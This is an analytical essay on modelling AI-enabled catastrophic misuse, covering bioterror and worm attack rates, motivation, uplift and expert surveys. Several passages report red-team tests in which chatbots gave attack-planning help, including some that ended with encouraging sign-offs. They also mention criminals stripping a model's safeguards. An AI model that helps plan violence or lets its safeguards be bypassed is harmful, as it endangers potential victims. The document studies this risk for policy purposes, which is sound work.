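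Each of these rates should be used only with the class size it was derived from. If AI made a quarter of individual professionals capable, a class of 100,000 would have 25,000 capable members, and a class of 10,000 would have 2,500. The larger class has a rate of about 20 attacks a year per million capable people and the smaller class about 200, so both give about one attack every two years. Combining 25,000 capable people with the rate of 200 would give five attacks a year, ten times too many.

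### Why the worm record transfers poorly to mass killing

The early worms suggest that people may be willing to do harmful things that they currently can't do. But they don't show what share of capable people would try to cause an epidemic, because most worm authors weren't trying to do anything comparable. Only two of the 13 early worms damaged data directly. The others mostly slowed networks, sent spam or attacked particular websites. The known motives included money, curiosity and showing off, and many authors probably didn't foresee how far their worms would spread.

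A virus that kills people offers no obvious way to make money, is a far more extreme way to show off, and could kill the person who made it. Making one also takes months of secret laboratory work, which gives a person many chances to reconsider, whereas a computer worm can begin as a prank and take two weeks of programming at home. These differences suggest a lower rate of attack for epidemics than for worms, but we can't tell from the worm record how much lower.

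Even within cybercrime, willingness to attack depends on the expected harm. A Ukrainian criminal group built Conficker, which infected about 10 million computers in 2008, but never used it for a major attack because it had drawn too much attention. The case is evidence that criminals are willing to spread a worm, but also evidence against their willingness to do as much damage with it as they can.

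### When skill and motive go together

A motivation rate describes a particular set of people, so it may not apply if AI makes different people capable. In Righetti's scenario with help for both laboratory and operational work, the shares of people capable of the laboratory work rise to 40%, 11% and 1%. With the same operational rates as before, the number of capable people grows from 97,500 to about 1.13 million. A modeler who applied the average pre-AI motivation rate of 0.079 per million to all 1.13 million would expect 0.089 attempts a year.

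That estimate is too high, because most of the newly capable people come from groups with lower rates. Using each group's rate gives 0.034 attempts a year, or one every 29 years. The number of capable people grows almost twelvefold, but the number of capable attackers grows only about 4.4-fold. Righetti also raises some of the rates in this scenario, but whether AI changes people's motives is a separate question.

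Using a separate rate for each group doesn't completely solve the problem, because skill and motive can also be correlated within a group. Suppose science graduates as a whole make 0.01 attempts per million people per year, the rate from past biological plots, and the 1% who are capable are ten times as likely to try as the rest. The rate is then 0.092 for capable graduates and 0.0092 for the others. The overall rate is almost the same as the rate for graduates who aren't capable, so a count of past plots would hardly reveal that the capable ones are more likely to try.

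Suppose AI makes another two million graduates capable in the laboratory. If capable people try more often because they know they could succeed, the newcomers' rate should rise to 0.092, or about one attempt every five or six years. If the cause is instead something that came with their training, such as years of thinking about dangerous viruses, the newcomers would keep the lower rate and make one attempt every 55 years. Both explanations fit the same history, but they differ tenfold in the number of attackers AI would add.

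The newcomers could also be more dangerous than existing experts. A trained biologist usually has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something strange. Someone who learns alone from an AI system may have neither. Some people will also acquire the ability because they want to use it, as Sotos suggested in modeling technological civilizations.

A trial might show that AI could enable two million more graduates to make a virus, but most of them will never spend months learning how. Those who do will mainly be people with a reason to learn, and would-be attackers have their motive before they start. To count these attackers, the modeler needs the number of people who want to attack and the share of them whom AI would make capable, rather than the total number of people AI could enable.

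The share of would-be attackers whom AI makes capable could differ from the share of participants it makes capable in a trial. Studies that Righetti cites find that many lone attackers are incompetent, and that between 21% and 76% of lone attackers reveal something about their plans, depending on the study's definition. If AI enabled 10% of ordinary graduates but only 3% of graduates who want to attack, using the trial result would overstate the number of new capable attackers more than threefold. If would-be attackers were unusually determined, the trial result could instead understate the number.

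## Whether AI also changes motivation and ambition

AI might make more people willing to attack, or lead those who would attack anyway to aim for more harm. A model that gives newly capable people the same motivation rate as everyone else in their skill group assumes that AI changes only what people can do. Righetti allows for greater willingness by doubling the motivation rates of the two less educated groups in the scenario where AI helps with both laboratory and operational work. The reason, given in one sentence of a footnote, is that more people might be willing to try if they know that AI greatly improves their chances.

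### How much better odds could matter

Righetti suggests that future work should link the motivation rate to the chance of success. A simple way to do this is

**new rate = old rate × (new chance ÷ old chance)^e**

where the chances are those that potential attackers perceive, and the exponent *e* measures how strongly people respond to them. In Righetti's scenario, the share of science graduates who could succeed in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11%. If graduates think their chance of success has risen by the same factor, the formula gives:

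| *e* | Motivation rate multiplied by | Graduates' attempts per million per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.33 |

To see what *e* means, suppose each potential attacker has a minimum chance of success below which they won't try. If *e* is 0, everyone who would try at an 11% chance would also try at 1%. If *e* is 0.3, about half of them would, and if *e* is 1, only one in eleven would.

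Righetti's doubling for graduates corresponds to an *e* of 0.29. For people with biology doctorates, the chance of laboratory success rises from 20% to 40%, but Righetti leaves their motivation rate at 0.3 per million, which implies an *e* of 0. Using 0.29 for them too would raise their rate to 0.37 per million. Trained biologists seem unlikely to be the only group whose motivation doesn't respond to better odds, so a modeler should use the same *e* for every group or explain the difference.

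Righetti's baseline rates suggest a stronger response. People with doctorates are 20 times as likely as graduates to succeed and 10 times as likely to try. If they tried more often only because their odds were better, *e* would be about 0.77, and an elevenfold improvement in graduates' odds would multiply their rate of attempts by about six. That is probably too high, because biologists are also more aware that such an attack is possible. But it shows that a doubling isn't an especially cautious assumption. Since both figures rest on judgment, a modeler should run the calculation with *e* at 0, 0.3 and 1 and report all three results.

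The formula uses perceived chances because people decide whether to start before they know if they would succeed. If AI raised the real chance elevenfold but potential attackers believed it had only tripled, an *e* of 0.3 would raise the motivation rate by 40% instead of doubling it. Exaggerated claims about AI could raise motivation more than the real chance justifies. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, use the term "false affordance" for a use that a tool seems to have but doesn't. If people wrongly believed that AI had made success five times as likely, the same *e* would give 60% more attempts, even though nobody had become more capable.

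Better odds might also make people persist for longer. Righetti assumes that all three groups are equally persistent, but notes that people with doctorates may make more attempts if they expect to succeed. Persistence is already part of the capable share, so a modeler should enter any increase there. The formula also fails when the old chance was practically zero, since even a tiny new chance is then an enormous relative increase. In that case, estimating the new rate directly is better.

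Cybercriminals are mostly after money, so they should respond to better odds of success more than most attackers. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) lists four things that would lead attackers to adopt AI: lower costs, the ability to reach many targets at once, less need for skill, and a better chance of evading defenses. AI-written phishing emails seemed to offer several of these. Yet the FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organization that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free domain names.

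The figures show that making one step of a crime easier need not produce more attempts, but they don't show that criminals ignore better odds. Lukošiūtė and Swanda think writing the emails was probably never the main obstacle, so AI may have hardly improved the odds. The figures also cover only the first year or so of a technology that has improved greatly since.

### Publicity, imitation and anger at AI

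News about AI-enabled weapons could give the idea of an attack to people who would never have thought of it. Righetti suggests that heavy coverage of a dangerous new virus might set off several attempts at once, and that some people might choose an epidemic because it would be new and shocking. Righetti's evidence is research on other kinds of violence, which suggests that media reports of suicides and public shootings lead to more of them. Righetti gives no figures for the size of this effect. The effect may be weak for organized groups, because COVID-19 seems to have done little to change their interest in biological weapons.

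A modeler can include imitation by assuming that each attempt inspires *k* further attempts on average. If each of those also inspires *k* more, the total number of attempts grows by a factor of

**1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)**

Imitation adds 11% to the number of attempts if *k* is 0.1 and doubles it if *k* is 0.5. Imitation can't cause the first attack of its kind, so it matters most in the years after one. A *k* measured for shootings would probably be too high for epidemics. Someone with a gun can copy a shooting within days, but making a virus takes months, and the impulse may pass in that time. *k* could rise if AI shortened the work.

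AI could also give people a motive for violence. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article on AI and political violence, argues that AI is creating grievances through lost jobs, surveillance, and fear for the future of humanity. In April 2026 a 20-year-old allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Investigators found online writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

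Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers needed help from an AI system. This kind of anger is a response to the whole industry, and one more model would probably add little to it. A company estimating the marginal risk of one new system should therefore count most of this anger in the baseline, but a government comparing today's world with one without AI should count it as part of the increase in risk.

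### How chatbots respond to violent plans

Someone who is drifting toward violence may tell a chatbot about it before telling another person, and the reply could encourage or discourage them. In a 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, eight of ten leading chatbots typically helped users who were planning violent attacks, and nine failed to reliably discourage them. According to Euronews (2026), the chatbots answered most requests for operational details even when the user claimed to be a minor. DeepSeek ended one answer about choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", although the user had asked about recent political assassinations and the address of a politician's office.

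These tests measured what chatbots wrote to researchers, not what anyone did afterwards. A researcher can get from a vague violent impulse to a detailed plan within minutes because they have already decided to ask for one, while a real user might take months or never get there. Short tests could also miss a chatbot that refuses at first but gives way, or becomes more encouraging, over a long conversation. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) calls for safety tests with longer, escalating conversations, and for responses that go beyond refusing or closing the account.

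Persuasion experiments do measure an effect on people. *Beyond Misuse* cites one with more than 8,000 participants in which AI-generated propaganda was about as persuasive as propaganda written by professionals. AI text curated by humans was more persuasive than AI text alone. If AI merely matches what human propagandists can already do, the main change is that propaganda becomes cheaper. Agreeing with an article also takes far less commitment than spending months on an attack. At a motivation rate of 0.03 per million per year, a group of 8,000 people would include about 0.0002 new attackers per year, so no experiment of this size could detect a doubling of the rate.

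Glazzard and colleagues doubt that AI will radicalize many people. People resist persuasion, pay attention selectively, and interpret messages through their existing beliefs and relationships. Technology often contributes to radicalization but rarely causes it, and terrorists' AI-generated content has to compete for attention with everyone else's. These are good reasons not to expect a large change in public opinion, but the motivation rate is so low that it could rise a lot without one. If chatbots pushed one more graduate in 50 million into an attempt each year, the rate would rise by two-thirds, from 0.03 to 0.05 per million.

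### Attackers who used chatbots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. Most public information about such cases comes from police and prosecutors, and courts have not yet tested many of the claims.

Two cases bear on whether AI changes motivation. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth with Sarai, a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. A British court later convicted him of treason. *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT to create* (Tsui and Riess, 2026) reports prosecutors' claim that a Massachusetts teenager asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about the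 killing of his family. The court entered a plea of not guilty. In both cases the person seems to have brought the idea to the chatbot, but that doesn't settle whether the conversations made him more likely to act on it.

In the other cases, AI reportedly helped with the work. *Beyond Misuse* describes the table's five cases from 2025, and ICCT describes the Montreal case. The Australian case comes from Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026).

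| Case | Reported use of AI | Factor it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion, January 2025 | Help with planning | Capability or success |
| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Writing a manifesto | Publicity for the attack |
| Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing, May 2025 | Research on explosives | Capability or success |
| Planned knife attack at an Israeli police station, May 2025 | Help with planning | Success |
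| Long Island arrest, June 2025 | Help with building seven explosive devices | Capability |
| Suspected school attack plan in Montreal, August 2026 | Possible help with planning | Unknown |
| Breach of court data in Sydney, 2026 | Writing code and "coaching" | Capability |

*Beyond Misuse* acknowledges that it is still unclear whether AI gave any of the 2025 attackers an ability they would otherwise have lacked or was just one more research tool. AI's effect on motivation is even harder to judge. Complete, dated chat logs could show whether a person had decided to attack before the conversations began and whether the replies changed the plan. But nobody can observe what that person would have done without a chatbot.

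Counting plots that involve AI doesn't show whether AI has changed motivation. Suppose a country has 100 plots a year, and the share of plotters who use chatbots rises from 5% to 40% because everyone is using them more. The number of AI-assisted plots rises from 5 to 40, even though there are no new attackers. To detect a change in motivation, a modeler has to look at the total number of plots and allow for the ordinary rise and fall of political violence.

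### What might put attackers off

Refusals are the most obvious obstacle, but they are unreliable. DW (2026) reports that the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 terrorism-related requests to 27 AI models, and that 32% of the requests produced usable information. If each request had an independent 32% chance of working, someone who tried five times would have an 85% chance of getting at least one useful answer. Real requests aren't independent, since a model that refuses once will often refuse again, but a user can switch to another model. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from all four chatbots they tried: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

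A refusal could still stop someone who isn't very committed, an effect that tests by determined investigators don't measure. Righetti expects most would-be attackers to give up within three months, so an early setback might matter to many of them.

Monitoring can also deter people or expose them. The Ukrainian news site Internetua, in *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026), reports that a 25-year-old Florida investment bank analyst described to ChatGPT a plan to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's safety systems flagged the messages and the information reached the FBI, so using a chatbot made him less likely to succeed. Local investigators treated the messages as preparation for a serious crime, and he pleaded guilty.

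If potential attackers know about cases like this, they will think they are less likely to succeed, because the company might report them. Suppose AI would raise the chance of success elevenfold, but people expect the company to report half of all plans. They then perceive only a 5.5-fold increase, and at an *e* of 0.3 the motivation rate rises by 67% instead of doubling. This deterrent is weaker for careful attackers, who can avoid a company's monitoring by running a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

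Good advice might discourage people too, if it shows them why a plan wouldn't work. Someone who thinks a plan has a 20% chance of success may learn from an AI system that the real figure is closer to 1%. With an *e* of 0.3, such people would be about 60% less likely to try. Some would respond by asking for a better plan. Cases where people gave up would rarely become public, because there would be no attack to investigate. Bad advice could also hinder people, since AI systems sometimes make things up.

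### Aiming higher and switching methods

People who would have attacked anyway might use AI to attempt something more ambitious, though history gives some reason to doubt that many will. Glazzard and colleagues point out that while governments worried about terrorists with cyberweapons and weapons of mass destruction, terrorists were turning to knives and vehicles. They generally prefer methods that are cheap, reliable and readily available. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, CSIS similarly expects AI to reinforce trends such as lone-actor violence rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism.

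Interviews with members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram fit this pattern. ICCT reports that members have used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, former members were very enthusiastic about AI, and some said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. The group has nevertheless kept using AI for conventional methods. One explanation is that AI also improves familiar methods, which reduces the incentive to switch. But if the group gave up on mass-casualty weapons because they were too difficult, its interest could return once AI made them easier.

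How a model should account for ambition depends on how it defines an attack. Righetti's motivation rate covers only people who try to make a contagious weapon, so it already includes the decision to pursue an epidemic instead of a bombing. If AI leads more people to make that choice, the motivation rate should rise. If it leads people who were already trying to cause an epidemic to aim for a deadlier one, the harm factor should rise instead. Raising both for the same change would count it twice.

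The worm attacks of 2017 show how much the harm factor can depend on the attacker's aims. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage even though its makers designed it to limit damage to Ukraine. WannaCry did about $1 billion, partly because its code contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours. With modest changes to the code, either worm could plausibly have done around $100 billion of damage. Attackers with the same skills but a different aim could therefore have caused ten times as much harm as NotPetya did, and a factor for whether anyone is willing to release a worm wouldn't capture that difference.

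Murray and colleagues use the term "target uplift" for one form of this effect, in which AI helps attackers go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims. A spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 may be an example. *Attack navigator*, Anthropic's misuse report, gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. They stood out because an AI agent ran the operation. It is unknown what they would have attempted without the agent.

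Greater ambition usually comes at the cost of a lower chance of success, so a modeler who raises the harm factor should also re-estimate the success rate. It also matters whether the attacker is new or has switched from another method. Suppose someone plans a conventional attack with a one in two chance of killing four people, for an expected two deaths. AI leads them to choose a plan that would kill 1,000 people if it worked:

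| Chance that the new plan works | Expected deaths from the new plan | Added by a new attacker | Added by someone who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A new attacker would otherwise have done nothing, so all the expected harm from their attack is marginal. For someone who switches, the modeler has to subtract the harm of the attack they gave up. In the second row, switching reduces expected deaths because the ambitious plan so rarely works. The subtraction hardly matters for epidemics. Righetti's figures are a 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if it does. That gives an expected 500,000 deaths per release, and a correction of two deaths is far smaller than the uncertainty in that number.

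The subtraction matters more in cybercrime, where the old and new crimes may do similar amounts of damage. In a model of ransomware, a criminal who switches from email fraud looks like a new attacker. If a separate model of email fraud still counts the same person, the combined total will be too high. A modeler who adds up several scenarios should therefore estimate how many of the new actors in each one came from the others, and subtract them from the scenarios they left.

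## How the model goes wrong and how to check it

Using the basic product means assuming that attackers act independently, defenses stay the same, and each factor can be estimated separately. None of these assumptions is quite true. Some of the resulting errors make the estimate too high and others too low, so adding a safety margin won't correct them.

### Attackers who copy, sell and compete

If attackers inspire imitators, a motivation rate taken from quiet years will be too low. If people sell their tools, the estimated number of capable people will also be too low, because a trial measures how many people can make a weapon themselves with AI help, and buyers don't need to make one. Suppose 1,000 hackers could develop a powerful exploit, and ten of them each sell theirs to 200 people who couldn't. Then 3,000 people are able to attack. Many respondents to Halstead and Righetti's worm survey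 worried about a similar scenario, in which skilled criminals steal an AI model, remove its safeguards and sell the exploits it produces. Modelers can correct for this by treating buyers as a separate skill group with its own size and motivation rate.

Competition between attackers makes the estimate too high. Suppose 1,000 companies are vulnerable to ransomware and each criminal group attacks 100 of them at random. Simple multiplication gives ten groups 1,000 victims. But if a company is worth nothing to the second group that attacks it, the ten groups find only about 650 victims, because they often choose the same ones. Doubling the number of groups to twenty raises the total to about 880, an increase of only 35%. A modeler can allow for this by estimating the number of available victims and capping the total. The correction hardly matters for epidemics, where one success is already a catastrophe.

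Attackers' rates of attack can also rise and fall together because the same conditions affect all of them. Suppose a modeler thinks next year will bring either 0.1 or 1.9 expected attacks, with equal probability. The average is 1, for which the usual formula gives a 63% chance of at least one attack. But the chance is 9.5% at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one, so the correct figure is their average, about 47%. The modeler can avoid this error by calculating the chance of an attack at each possible rate and then averaging the results.

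### What happens after the first attack

Halstead and Righetti model only the first major worm of the year because they can't predict how people would react to it. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that reaction. Suppose attacks arrive at a rate of two a year until the first one, and then the rate changes:

| Effect of the first attack | Yearly rate afterwards | Expected attacks in the year |
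|---|---|---|
| Defenders improve security | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| None | 2 | 2.0 |
| Others imitate it | 4 | 3.1 |

The chance of at least one attack is 86% in every row, so the reaction that follows doesn't affect an estimate of the first attack. It does affect total damage, so a modeler who needs to estimate that should report all three rows.

The history of worms supports the first row, but only over several years. Microsoft began regular security updates only after four years of major worms. In 2017, the warning from WannaCry didn't prevent NotPetya six weeks later. A modeler should therefore be cautious about assuming that defenders will learn in time to prevent a second attack.

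### AI also helps defenders

The worm model's formula for marginal risk explicitly assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, so its estimate is too high if AI also finds flaws that software companies then repair. Halstead and Righetti think the balance between attackers and defenders changes over time. AI can speed up finding flaws, exploiting them and writing repairs, but it has less influence on how quickly users install the repairs. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took around 100 days for half of users to install a repair. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of widely used software now probably install an update within two weeks to three months.

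Attackers benefit most during that gap. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos produced exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. In the longer run, companies can use similar systems to check software before release. New versions of major operating systems appear about once a year, so Halstead and Righetti expect this benefit to begin 6 to 12 months after the AI tools arrive.

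The sign of the marginal risk can therefore depend on the period the modeler chooses. Suppose the baseline chance of an attack is 5% a year, and a new AI system doubles the rate of attack for three months and then halves it for nine. The chance over the year is about 4.4%, which is below the baseline. A modeler who extended the rate from the first three months to the whole year would report 10%. The two periods need separate estimates, especially because attacks in the first three months do real harm even if the risk over the whole year is lower.

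The delay is likely to be longer in biology because a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured. One of Righetti's reviewers pointed out that knowing a virus's genetic sequence from the start could speed up work on a vaccine. A faster vaccine would lower the harm per successful attack without changing the number of attackers.

### Errors that multiply

Splitting an estimate into many factors can bias it downward. People may hesitate to give any step a high probability, or fail to make each step conditional on the one before. If an estimator sets each of six factors 20% too low, the product is 26% of the correct value. Righetti warned reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy" and asked them to estimate the final results separately from the factors, so they could depart from the product if it looked wrong.

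Another problem is that AI may change several factors at once. In Righetti's simulations, raising only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10%, keeps the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their motivation rate, to one per million, keeps it below 33,000. Raising both gives a median above 100,000. A modeler who tests one factor at a time would miss this result, so it is better to vary pairs of factors that AI might change together.

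An interval will also be too narrow if the modeler treats correlated errors as independent. Suppose two factors each have a 90% interval whose top is ten times its bottom. If the errors are independent, the top of the product's interval is about 26 times the bottom. If one mistaken belief makes both factors too high or both too low, the top is 100 times the bottom. For example, someone who overestimates how much people learn from AI might overestimate both laboratory and operational success. The modeler should run the simulation with independent errors and with correlated ones.

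With intervals this wide, the median is a poor summary of expected harm. Righetti's simulations give a median of 2,000 deaths a year without the AI capability (90% interval 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with it (1,200 to 305,000). If both distributions are roughly lognormal, their averages are about 8,000 and 58,000, because a few very bad possibilities pull the average up. The marginal risk is then about 50,000 deaths a year using averages, compared with 12,000 using medians. A decision-maker who wants the long-run average should use the larger figure, although it depends heavily on the part of the distribution with the least evidence.

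The same is true of the number of deaths in an epidemic. Most of the sources and forecasts that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. If the average excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range falls to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

### A few people may carry most of the risk

Righetti assumes that a virus is equally likely to cause an epidemic, and would kill the same number of people, whether a trained biologist or a novice releases it. Most reviewers seem to have doubted this. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave the three skill groups different chances of starting an epidemic. One reviewer expected people with doctorates in molecular biology to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates.

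Even a smaller difference would change the result. In the earlier calculation from Righetti's central estimates, people with biology doctorates make about three-quarters of the expected attempts by capable attackers before AI. If each of their attempts did ten times as much expected harm as anyone else's, they would account for 97% of the harm. When AI makes more than a million people capable and motivation rates stay the same, attempts grow 4.4-fold, but expected harm would grow only 2.3-fold because most of the newcomers are novices.

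Treating all attackers as equally dangerous exaggerates the relative effect of AI that mainly helps novices, and could understate the effect of AI that helps experts do something new. Giving each skill group its own harm factor fixes both errors, if someone can estimate those factors.

### Attackers who choose their plans

Some risk analysts object to the whole method. Engineers developed probabilistic risk analysis for systems such as nuclear reactors, but terrorists, unlike reactor parts, might study a safety report to find its weak points. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* (2011), Brown and Cox argue that attackers can research their options before choosing and may know things that the defenders don't, so even unbiased, well-calibrated experts could give misleading probabilities.

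Suppose there are ten possible plans and experts correctly judge that each has a 10% chance of working. A model would put the attacker's chance of success at 10%. But if the attacker can find out in advance which plans would work, the attack fails only if none of them would, so the chance of success is 65%. The model's estimate is too low by a factor of more than six.

Fixed probabilities can also exaggerate the value of a defense. Suppose ten attackers use a method that succeeds 10% of the time, and an alternative would succeed 8% of the time. Better security then cuts the first method's success rate to 2%. A model that holds the attackers' choice of method constant predicts that expected successes will fall from 1 to 0.2. If all ten attackers switch to the alternative, expected successes fall only to 0.8.

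The National Academies made a similar criticism in a 2008 review of the US Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism model. They recommended modeling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defenses and pursue their own goals, instead of assigning a fixed probability to each of their choices. Brown and Cox recommend looking for policies that work acceptably under many assumptions about what attackers know.

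One reply is that the alternatives have problems too. A model of a terrorist's choices needs assumptions about what the terrorist wants and knows, and real attackers often choose badly. Ezell and colleagues reviewed the same debate in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) and concluded that no single method was likely to be enough. Righetti similarly recommends using simple models alongside a qualitative discussion of the threat and a range of expert opinions. Simple models don't guarantee agreement, though. Righetti notes that Bunn and Mueller used similar models but reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

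The objection is strongest when someone uses the model to decide which target or method to defend, because a determined attacker can switch to another. It is weaker when someone uses the model to estimate how much one new ability adds to the risk from people with few alternatives. A lone attacker usually can't test in advance whether a virus would cause an epidemic, so their chance of success is closer to the 10% in the example than to the 65%. AI could change this by helping people compare plans, and a modeler should then raise the success rate as well as the number of capable people.

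### One hard question or many easy ones

If the model depends on experts' judgment anyway, it might be simpler to ask them for the final answer. A critic of SaferAI's cyber models argues that experts who see everything a new AI system can do and estimate the yearly damage directly will be more accurate than a model that multiplies the success rates of many small steps. For example, the number of attacks might rise sharply once they became profitable, then fall as defenders spent more or criminals ran out of easy victims. Experts estimating total damage can account for these changes, which a model that multiplies fixed rates leaves out. The critic still wants experts to explain their reasoning, with explicit calculations where these help, so that others can check it.

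SaferAI's modelers reply that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to answer. They also cite studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates, though they admit that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. They mainly argue that a direct estimate doesn't show where the risk comes from, which makes it less useful for choosing a safeguard or a test. Two experts who give different totals may also have imagined different attacks, which is harder to notice when the question is broad.

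Experts agree more on narrow questions, but the critic argues that this agreement can hide a disagreement about how the steps fit together. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about the structure, which the modeler has chosen for them. SaferAI concedes that its models treat factors as independent and leave out how attackers and defenders react to each other. It could add links between factors, but someone would have to estimate those too, and bad estimates might do more harm than good.

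Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that dividing an estimate into factors makes it more accurate in some cases, but that simple models generally do as well as complex ones or better when data are scarce. This suggests using a few factors to explain the risk and a direct estimate to check the total. SaferAI's modelers would also like to compare the two methods, but haven't yet had the time or the money to pay enough experts. The comparison would be most informative if different people answered the two sets of questions, since anyone who has just seen the model's answer may stay close to it.

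### What an empty record shows

No terrorist has caused an epidemic, which might seem to show that the baseline risk is very low. But the baseline of about 0.8% a year calculated earlier, for attempts by capable attackers, gives only a 15% chance of at least one in 20 years. An empty record is therefore what the model predicts. It is also what much lower rates predict:

| True chance per year | Chance of no attempt in 20 years |
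|---|---|
| 0.08% | 98% |
| 0.8% | 85% |
| 8% | 19% |
| 14% | 5% |

Twenty years with no observed attempts barely help distinguish the first two rows, and they make the third unlikely but still possible. A modeler who began by treating the first three rates as equally likely would now assign them probabilities of 49%, 42% and 9%. The modeler's average rate, weighted by these probabilities, would fall from about 3% to 1.1% a year. If the true rate were 0.8%, the modeler would need more than 370 years of observation to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. The test is weaker if some attempts go unnoticed.

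Failed attempts are a stronger test because the model predicts many more of them. Righetti's motivation rates describe capable people, but if they applied to everyone in the three skill groups, about 2.6 people a year would spend at least a month trying to cause an epidemic, or nearly 80 in 30 years. The database of past biological plots lists only 13 cases since 1993.

The rates could still be right despite this sixfold gap, because some plots go unrecorded and people who couldn't succeed may be less likely to try. But most of the predicted attempts come from the 200 million people without a science degree, so their rate of 0.01 per million is the first to question.

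Worms do have a historical record, but it leaves their yearly rate very uncertain. Since 2009, two data-damaging worms have each caused at least $1 billion of damage, which Halstead and Righetti convert to a chance of around 13% a year. Two independent events in 16 years would give a 90% interval of roughly 2% to 40% for the yearly rate. But both worms used exploits from the same leak. If the leak counts as one event, the interval for such events is about 0.3% to 30% a year, a hundredfold range.

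### Asking other people about epidemics

The 11 reviewers of Righetti's model gave their estimates in March and April 2025. Righetti chose six experts whose published views differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended five superforecasters who had given good answers in its survey. The reviewers estimated each factor, saw what the model implied, and then gave a final judgment. They could revise their answers after reading a summary of everyone's reasons.

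The institute's larger survey, also from 2025, provides a more independent check, because its 68 respondents did not see Righetti's estimates. The table gives each group's figures without and with AI help for both laboratory and operational work, or the closest question the survey asked:

| | Capable people | Chance of an epidemic per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 89,000 → 981,000 | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
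| Median expert reviewer | 75,000 → 350,000 | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey | Not comparable | 0.3% → about 2% | Not comparable |

The experts' starting estimate was close to Righetti's, but they thought AI would make far fewer people capable, adding 275,000 instead of 892,000. Some reviewers doubted that AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems, and one expected the cost of equipment to limit the increase. Several were unsure how useful it was to treat operational success as a separate factor. Another reviewer said the process seemed likely to compound errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through."

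The experts' median estimates rise almost fivefold for the number of capable people, threefold for the chance of an epidemic and only 1.4-fold for deaths. These differences may partly result from taking medians, because the median for each quantity can come from a different expert. To measure how much the experts thought AI would change the risk, a modeler should calculate the change in each expert's estimates and then take the median of those changes.

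Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest, and in several cases their 90% intervals for the same factor didn't overlap. The typical interval spanned about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths. The medians also aren't independent of Righetti's reasoning, because the reviewers had read it.

The larger survey avoids that problem but has others. Its baseline of 0.3% includes epidemics from laboratory accidents, which Righetti suggests may explain why it is higher. If accidents made up half of the baseline and AI didn't affect them, the chance of a deliberate epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.85%, or twelvefold instead of sevenfold. The survey also supplied some of the evidence for Righetti's own factors, such as laboratory success. Comparing the model with the survey's direct forecasts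 can therefore show whether the model is consistent with the respondents' other beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are right.

### Two estimates of worm damage

The worm survey asked for the factors of the model and also for the risk itself. The model implies that AI help with exploits would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. The direct answers for 2026 were:

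| | Without further AI progress | With AI help for exploits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage, median expert | About 12% | 41% | 3.5-fold |
| The same, median superforecaster | About 5% | 15% | 3-fold |
| Total yearly damage, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5-fold |
| The same, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3-fold |

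The total damage figures are much higher than the model's, and Halstead and Righetti call the baseline figures implausible. Past worms suggest damage of around $1 billion a year. Counting all worms instead of only the first can't explain a tenfold difference, because when the chance of a large worm is 12% a year, later worms add only about 7% to the expected number.

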